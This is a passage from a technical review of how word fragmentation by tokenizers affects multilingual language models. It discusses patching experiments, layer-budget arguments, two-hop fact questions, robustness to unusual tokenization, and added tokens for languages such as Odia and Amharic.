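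The same analysis found many partly correct answers that an automatic score would count as failures, such as *actress* for *actor* or *arrow* for *archer*. In every setting that the speakers classified, partly correct answers were more common than completely wrong ones. A vector can therefore place a word in the right area of meaning before the model can produce the exact word from it, so a single onset layer for "the concept" is a simplification.

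Rare words were the hardest to transfer. With patching, the model failed to translate some of them correctly at almost every checkpoint, and it did worse on the rarest French and Spanish words than in normal translation. Any comparison between languages therefore has to use words of similar frequency. Otherwise, the effect of a word being rare will look like an effect of splitting it into many tokens.

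### Where features become shared

Patching tests whether a vector from one language works in another. A cross-layer transcoder can show which parts of the model's computation are shared across languages. It is a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later layers, so researchers can trace how early features lead to later features.

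Harrasse and colleagues used this tool on their twelve-layer models. Sharing between languages peaked in layers 5 and 6, shortly after the layers that reassembled Arabic words. They report that at this peak Arabic reaches the same shared representations as the other languages despite its higher fertility, which would mean that it catches up by the middle of the model.

The sharing curve alone can't establish this, because it combines all five languages. A feature that responds equally to all five has the maximum score of $\ln 5$. A feature that responds equally to the other four but not to Arabic still scores $\ln 4$, or 86% of the maximum. Arabic could therefore start activating the shared features a layer or two late and only slightly lower a curve that is rising steeply anyway. A separate curve for each language would settle the question. The Arabic curve could show how much of the feature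 activity on Arabic text at each layer comes from features that also respond to English text with the same meaning.

The individual examples point more clearly to a weaker signal in Arabic than to a late one. The researchers asked the models for the opposite of "men". When the prompt was in Arabic, a cluster of features for men and women was missing in the model trained on 90% English but present in the one trained on 50% English. The two models shared a tokenizer, so the difference came from their training text. When the researchers added the missing cluster's contribution to the residual stream, the 90% English model gave the correct Arabic answer.

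In another task, the model had to say what football, cycling and baseball have in common. Even the model trained on equal amounts of all five languages failed in Arabic, and strengthening a cluster of features for naming sports corrected its answer. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this failure to fragmentation, but strengthening those features almost supplies the answer. The correction shows that the late layers could express the result. It doesn't show whether the model originally failed because it had too few layers to compute the result, too little training text, or too weak a signal from the fragments.

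They also found that the input vectors of a prompt's tokens pointed less strongly towards the relevant clusters in languages with more fragmentation (a correlation of −0.82). This is almost inevitable for a measurement taken before the first layer, because the fragment *ad* contains little of the meaning "radar" until the model has combined it with its neighbours. The correlation indicates how much the model has to reassemble, but not how many layers it needs to do so.

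### A direct test of the delay

The experiments that patch a whole series of layers can't show when a concept becomes usable, because they insert finished and unfinished vectors together. Replacing the vector at the word in only one layer would avoid this. *Separating Tongue from Thought* patched single layers at the answer position, and Busigin and Pinter did so at the last fragment of split English words. A direct test would combine the two by patching single layers at the last fragment and checking whether the concept takes effect in another language.

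Suppose a source word is split into nine tokens, and by layer 6 the last token's vector contains the information needed from the other eight. If a researcher copies only the last token's vector from layer 2 into the target prompt, the model can't complete the word, because the other eight tokens aren't there. Their absence no longer matters if the vector comes from layer 8, because it already contains that information. The table compares the two designs for this invented case, with the crossover at layer 16.

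| Layers replaced | Source word has one token | Source word has nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and all later ones | source concept | source concept |
| 8 and all later ones | source concept | source concept |
| 18 and all later ones | target concept | target concept |
| 2 only | source concept | not the source concept |
| 8 only | source concept | source concept |
| 18 only | target concept | target concept |

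Only the fourth row distinguishes the two words. Repeating it for every layer would show where the longer word starts to take effect. If $P_j(w)$ is the probability of the source concept after replacing layer $j$ alone, the onset for a word $w$ could be

$$c(w) = \min\left\{\, j : P_j(w) \geq 0.8 \, \max_{k} P_k(w) \right\}$$

The delay is then the average difference in $c(w)$ between words with many tokens and words with few. If the maximum is close to zero, the concept never became usable in the model, and the word should be counted separately as lost.

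The two groups of words must match in meaning and in frequency in the training text. The models that Harrasse and colleagues trained are a good place to start, because they learned from published web collections in which researchers could count words. Researchers could then compare a three-token Arabic word with an equally frequent one-token German word for the same concept. These models have only twelve layers and use learned position vectors, though, so layer counts measured in them might not carry over to larger models with rotary encoding.

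The word in the target prompt should be a single token. Patching replaces only the last fragment, so the earlier fragments of a longer word would remain and could interfere. Körner and colleagues found signs that some information from the original prompt survives a patch. When the source and target prompts used the same pair of languages, patching was no more accurate than normal translation and was often less accurate.

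As in the copying experiments in English, the onset is only a lower limit, because later layers can still finish recognizing a half-recognized word. For an upper limit, a researcher could insert the vector from layer $j$ just before the crossover, leaving only a layer or two to finish recognizing the word. This could also fail because vectors from different layers differ in scale and form, but single-token words would have the same problem, so they could serve as the baseline.

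Researchers could then compare the measured delays with those that pairwise merging predicts, which are two layers for Hindi and three for Odia. If the onsets were equal but more words were lost in Odia, that would suggest that the problem is words the model has not learned, rather than depth.

A further experiment would test whether a delay affects the rest of the computation. The crossover depends on the target prompt, so the researcher would move the fragmented word into that prompt and patch in a fixed source concept. Suppose the onset has moved from layer 4 to layer 7. If the crossover stays at layer 16, the slack between onset and crossover has absorbed the delay. If it moves to layer 19, the delay has carried over to the answer position, leaving three fewer layers for everything that follows.

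## Whether a later start harms performance

If late words harm a model's answers, the harm should be clearest in questions that chain two facts, which probably leave the least slack.

### When the first of two facts arrives too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions in *Hopping Too Late* from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono without writing down Lennon's name. The researchers discarded questions that a model could complete from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of the performer is". They then compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

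For each question, they used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could read the intermediate name from the last token of the song title. They also estimated the layer at which this information began to reach the end of the prompt, partly by blocking attention to the title in seven layers at a time. The table gives the average layers for six models.

| Model | Layers | Name readable, right answers | Name readable, wrong answers | Reaches the end, right answers | Reaches the end, wrong answers |
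|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later when the model failed. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, the name also became readable before information moved to the end of the prompt when the model succeeded, but only afterwards when it failed, which is what negative slack would look like. These averages are rough because they include only the names that Patchscopes could read, which was 41% to 78% of them. The researchers also counted any change in a wrong answer as a sign that information had moved, but a right answer had to become wrong to count.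 The looser criterion probably makes the movement look earlier in the failures.

Biran and colleagues used a method they call back-patching to test whether lateness caused the failures. They saved a vector from a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This gave the model more layers in which to use the late result. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

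These figures are an upper limit, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 ways to pair a layer with an earlier one, and some may produce the right answer by luck. Nobody knows in advance which pair to use, and Biran and colleagues expect that letting the model write out its intermediate steps would work far better.

Back-patching also helps the model in two ways at once, by adding layers and by sending the intermediate name through early layers that may store facts the late layers lack. Biran and colleagues emphasise the missing facts. If they are right, the formula for $S$ underestimates the harm of a delay because it counts only the remaining layers.

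This is the best precedent for the last step of the layer-budget argument, but it covers English questions, and the delay comes from recalling a fact rather than reassembling a word. In the four Llama models, back-patching also worked slightly more often at the end of the prompt than at the title, so a late result at the title may not be the main problem. A direct test would split the title into more tokens and compare the loss on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and "The performer of Imagine is". If the model misreads the split title, the loss should rise about equally on both prompts. If it runs short of layers, the loss should rise mainly on the longer prompt, and back-patching over a few layers should reverse the increase.

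### Layers that models can spare

Other experiments suggest that models have more layers than they need for most predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. Changing the middle layers did little harm, while changing the earliest and last layers did the most.

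Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the second half of the layers in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, these layers contributed much less to the residual stream than the first half, and skipping them had a much smaller effect on later computation. If removing a middle layer does a model little harm, delaying reassembly by three or four layers should usually do little harm too.

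However, a spare layer helps only if it can do the delayed work. Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that models use additional depth to combine more intermediate results when a question has more steps. They also found that each layer of a shallow model corresponds best to the layer at the same relative depth in a deeper one, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. A model could therefore have many nearly idle layers at the end and still fail a two-step question, because those layers have not learned to look up the second fact. The deletion experiments also average over predictions, most of which don't require a chain of facts.

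The results for the three Pythia models suggest that the correspondence by relative depth does not extend to reassembly. If it did, large models would have the problem too.

### The same text, split more finely

Researchers can test the effect on performance more directly by giving a model the same text in more tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this in English on 20 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading, either splitting each prompt's tokens at random or reducing the whole prompt to single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi used a similar method across 27 languages and six tests in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. The losses below are shares of each model's normal score.

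| Study | Model | Layers | Loss, random splits | Loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, English | OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
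| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Splitting words more finely clearly lowers performance, and splitting them into single characters lowers it more than splitting them randomly. But the number of layers doesn't explain which models lose the most performance. In English, the model with the fewest layers lost the least, and the losses of two 32-layer models differed by more than a factor of two. Training must account for much of the difference between models.

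Zheng and colleagues traced part of models' ability to handle unusual splits to instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to answer requests. Before that stage, models given single characters produced garbled words such as *haviin*, although their replies sometimes showed that they had understood the request. The researchers suggest that the models treated the odd tokens as spelling mistakes and imitated them. After instruction tuning, the same architecture with the same number of layers wrote fluent answers. An unusual split can ruin a model's output even when the model has understood the input.

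Finer splitting improved performance on some tasks. Llama-3.1-8B identified what a piece of computer code does in 83% of cases when the prompt was split into single characters, compared with 69% with normal tokens. It also counted letters more accurately. Access to individual characters helps with these tasks, and this benefit evidently outweighed any harm from having to reassemble words.

The position of token boundaries can matter far more than the number of tokens. The largest gain came from moving the boundaries while keeping the number of tokens the same. Llama's tokenizer divides a ten-digit number from the left into groups of three, three, three and one. When Zheng and colleagues divided it from the right instead, so that the groups matched thousands and millions, accuracy in addition and subtraction rose from 37% to 70%.

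Ghosh and Jyothi checked whether this also holds for ordinary text. They repeated a multilingual test of science questions, using only alternative splits whose token counts were within 5% of normal. Most of the loss remained. The layer-budget argument can't easily explain this result, because the model had about the same number of pieces to reassemble. A defender could reply that unfamiliar pieces take more layers to recognize, but the model normally receives Odia text in familiar pieces.

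The pattern across languages fits the argument better. Languages that the tokenizer already splits heavily were more sensitive to further changes. Similarly, within English, the model was less likely to answer a question correctly after a random split if the question had more tokens per word, even after controlling for whether the model normally answered it correctly. An increase of 0.1 tokens per word was associated with about 10% lower odds of a correct answer. However, questions with more tokens per word also tend to contain rarer words.

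If models were running out of layers, their scores should fall more on demanding tasks than on easy ones. With random splits, Qwen3-8B lost 19.9% of its score on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 6.7% on Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension. Part of this gap comes from guessing, which gets a quarter of the Belebele questions right on average. Counting only the score above 25% raises the Belebele loss to 9.7%, still about half the loss in mathematics. But Gemma-3-12B lost almost the same share on both tests, 7.9% on MGSM and 7.4% on Belebele. Zheng and colleagues found that, in English, scores fell more on multiple-choice tests than on tests with free answers, whereas Ghosh and Jyothi found the reverse across languages.

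Larger models lost somewhat less performance. The loss on MGSM fell from 21.1% in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 19.9% in the 8-billion version and 16.2% in the 14-billion version. On MLQA, which asks for short answers about a passage, it fell from 14.6% to 12.0% and 10.8%. The two smaller models both have 36 layers, so the improvement between them can't come from depth. The largest has 40 layers but also wider vectors, so its bigger improvement on MGSM may not come from depth alone.

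Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on English science questions, each in up to 30 different tokenizations. Accuracy improved in every language and with every kind of split, but random splits still caused a relative loss of about 8.6%, compared with 8.5% before training. If unfamiliarity with unusual splits were the whole problem, this training should have narrowed the gap. However, the training set had only 1,116 questions, far less text than the model learned its normal tokens from.

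The method also doesn't work for the languages that matter most. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu, out of the main analysis because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. Text in these languages can't be split much further, so a test has to use fewer pieces instead.

### Merging fragments into new tokens

Suppose a model has a new token for ଫୁଲ, the Odia word for "flower", with a starting vector that already represents the whole word. The model no longer has to reassemble the word from several tokens, so $r$ falls to zero and the layers it used for reassembly become available for other work. If a shortage of layers was hurting performance, the model's answers should improve, most of all in languages whose words are split into the most tokens.

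Kaplan and colleagues added single tokens for whole English words to a model, using vectors from inside the model and leaving all its other weights unchanged. The model could read and write the new tokens, and its predictions of English text stayed as good as before or became slightly better. This is compatible with a small benefit from saved layers. But English words have few fragments, so a large gain wouldn't be expected even if the argument is right.

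Mehta and colleagues ran the more relevant test, because FragMend adds tokens in languages such as Odia and Burmese. They used a mapping learned from existing tokens to convert the recovered vectors into input vectors, so the model received at the start what it would normally compute in a later layer.

The expected gains did not appear. Four modified Qwen3.5 models sorted texts by topic about as accurately as the originals, although they split the texts into far fewer tokens. In the main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, high-resource languages in non-Latin scripts mostly kept their accuracy when a small set of added words was replaced with a larger one, while low-resource languages in those scripts, whose token counts fell most, lost a moderate amount. If the layer budget were binding, the low-resource languages should have fared better than the high-resource ones.

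However, imperfect vectors for the new tokens could hide a real benefit. Mehta and colleagues trained only the input and output vectors, on about 2,000 or 20,000 text sequences. They did not retrain the layers, which had learned to process fragments. An early layer that normally combines three characters may do something unhelpful when it receives a whole word.

Their own design tests show how large such effects can be. The model answered 45% of the Odia reading questions correctly with one method of choosing the starting vectors, and 63% with another that excluded very short tokens and preferred vectors from complete words. Excluding the short tokens accounted for most of the difference, though it changed the number of tokens in a text by only about 1%. When such choices can change accuracy by 18 points, a gain of two or three points from freed layers would be impossible to detect.

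Sorting texts by topic is also a poor test of the layer budget, since a model may need only a few familiar words to recognize an article about sport. Two-step questions in Odia would be a better test, ideally after training the whole model with the new tokens long enough for its layers to adapt. Cheng and colleagues did train their Engram lookup together with the rest of the model, and their result remains the best evidence that freeing early layers can help.

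### Two-layer models in Amharic and Hausa

A shortage of layers should be easiest to see in a model with very few of them. In *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, Antall and Saha (2026) trained two-layer models to find dates and the names of people, places and organizations in Amharic and Hausa news. Amharic is written in a script in which each character combines a consonant with a vowel, while Hausa uses Latin letters. They trained tokenizers that split the text more or less finely and kept the models the same size.

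In Hausa, every finer split made the results worse, by up to 10.7 points of F1, a score that combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. In Amharic, finer splits raised F1 by up to 7.7 points. This gain peaked at about twice the normal number of tokens per word and was gone at 2.4 times. So more fragments can help even a model with only two layers. Antall and Saha suggest that finer units suit Amharic because related words share consonants but often not whole characters, while most Hausa words were already close to single tokens, though they note that two languages are too few to establish this.

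The effect was also inconsistent within Amharic. The researchers tested a tokenizer based on word roots against a control that split words just as finely but assigned the roots at random. The control scored 4.25 points higher than ordinary byte-pair encoding in their first implementation and 3.39 points lower in their second, which used new code, a different analysis of roots and a larger model. They did not find the cause of the reversal. Using the real roots instead of random ones improved the score by almost five points both times, without adding any tokens.

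One result fits the layer-budget argument well. A model has to give each word one label, and Antall and Saha took it either from the word's first token or from the average over all its tokens. In the two-layer models, averaging improved the Amharic scores by 2 to 13 points. In two pretrained models with 12 layers, it made a difference of less than one point. Averaging combines a word's tokens after the last layer, so it may have helped the shallow models because they had too few layers to combine the tokens themselves. But the pretrained models had also seen far more text, and in the second implementation the benefit no longer grew with the number of tokens per word.

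All of these models were weak. The best Amharic score in the first implementation was about 26 out of 100, after training on only 1,750 sentences. Models this weak may fail to recognize a word for many reasons before a lack of layers matters.

### Comparing languages with the same answers

Mathematics problems allow a comparison in which only the language of the input changes, because the answer is the same number in every language. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, gave 250 school problems in 11 languages to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They made each model reason in the language of the problem, cut the reasoning off at different points, and asked for the answer at once. If $a(r)$ is the accuracy after a share $r$ of the reasoning, their summary measure is

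$$\text{AUTC} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,dr$$

which is the average accuracy over all cut-off points. A model that knows the answer early gets a high value. The table shows some of the results for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

| Language | Script | Resources | AUTC, 7B | AUTC, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | high | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| French | Latin | high | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Thai | Thai | middle | 0.37 | 0.69 |
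| Bengali | Bengali | middle | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Telugu | Telugu | low | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Swahili | Latin | low | 0.10 | 0.38 |

Resources predict these values much better than fragmentation does. These models use nearly the same tokenizer as Qwen3, whose tokenizer splits Bengali and Telugu, among other languages, almost into characters. Yet the larger model did almost as well in Bengali as in French, and far better than in Swahili, which uses Latin script. Heavy fragmentation evidently doesn't prevent a model from reaching an answer early when it has enough training text in the language.

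"Early" here means early in the written reasoning, not in the early layers. Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to record the correct answer's rank at each layer. The answer is always a number, so a late switch to another script can't distort this comparison as it does in translation. If slow reassembly held back the whole computation in Telugu, the Telugu curve should rise later than the English one. The curves were nearly alike in all languages, even where accuracy differed widely.

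A delay of one or two layers still might not show up in such curves. The researchers tracked only the first token of each answer, and Qwen models write numbers digit by digit, so a layer may rank the correct digit highly just because some digit has to come next. The answer also comes after many sentences of reasoning, so the model may have stored most of what it needs at earlier positions.

Comparisons of whole test scores are harder to interpret. *TokLens* (2026) found that measures of tokenizer quality predicted models' scores across languages on a multilingual knowledge test. In the Qwen2.5 family, languages in which more words remained single tokens also gained more from larger models. If reassembly took a fixed number of layers, fragmented languages should instead catch up as models became deeper. However, the study describes its evidence as correlational and partly confounded with the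 training data.

### What else fragmentation costs

Fragmentation can also lower accuracy in ways unrelated to layers, most obviously by making texts longer. With Qwen3's token ratio of 9.79, a text of 1,000 tokens in English takes about 9,800 in Odia. Mehta and colleagues point out that users pay more and wait longer. A document that fits into the model's context window in English may also not fit in Odia. The number of pairs of positions that attention compares grows with the square of the length, so in this case it is about 96 times larger.

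Splitting words into more tokens also reduces what a model learns from a given number of training tokens. A billion tokens of Odia contain about as much content as 100 million tokens of English. Two languages can therefore have equal shares of the training tokens but very different numbers of facts, words and examples.

Attention may also become diluted. Suppose one token in a text is relevant, and its attention score is higher than that of every other token by $a$. In a text of $n$ tokens, it receives the weight

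$$w = \frac{e^a}{e^a + n - 1}$$

For $a = 5$ and $n = 100$, the weight is 60%. If the same content takes 979 tokens, it falls to 13%, and irrelevant fragments receive the rest. A model can compensate by raising the relevant score by about 2.3. It may learn to do this in training, but perhaps not if it has seen few long texts in the language. Several fragments of a relevant word may also attract attention together, so the real effect is likely to be smaller.

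Ambiguous fragments can also cause a model to misinterpret a word at any layer, and each additional token it generates is another chance to make a mistake.

More layers would not shorten a text or give the model more Odia to learn from. A researcher could measure the effect of length separately by inserting meaningless filler tokens between the words of an English text until it had as many tokens as its Odia translation. The English words would stay whole, so the model would have nothing extra to reassemble. If accuracy still fell, length alone would explain part of the disadvantage of languages like Odia.
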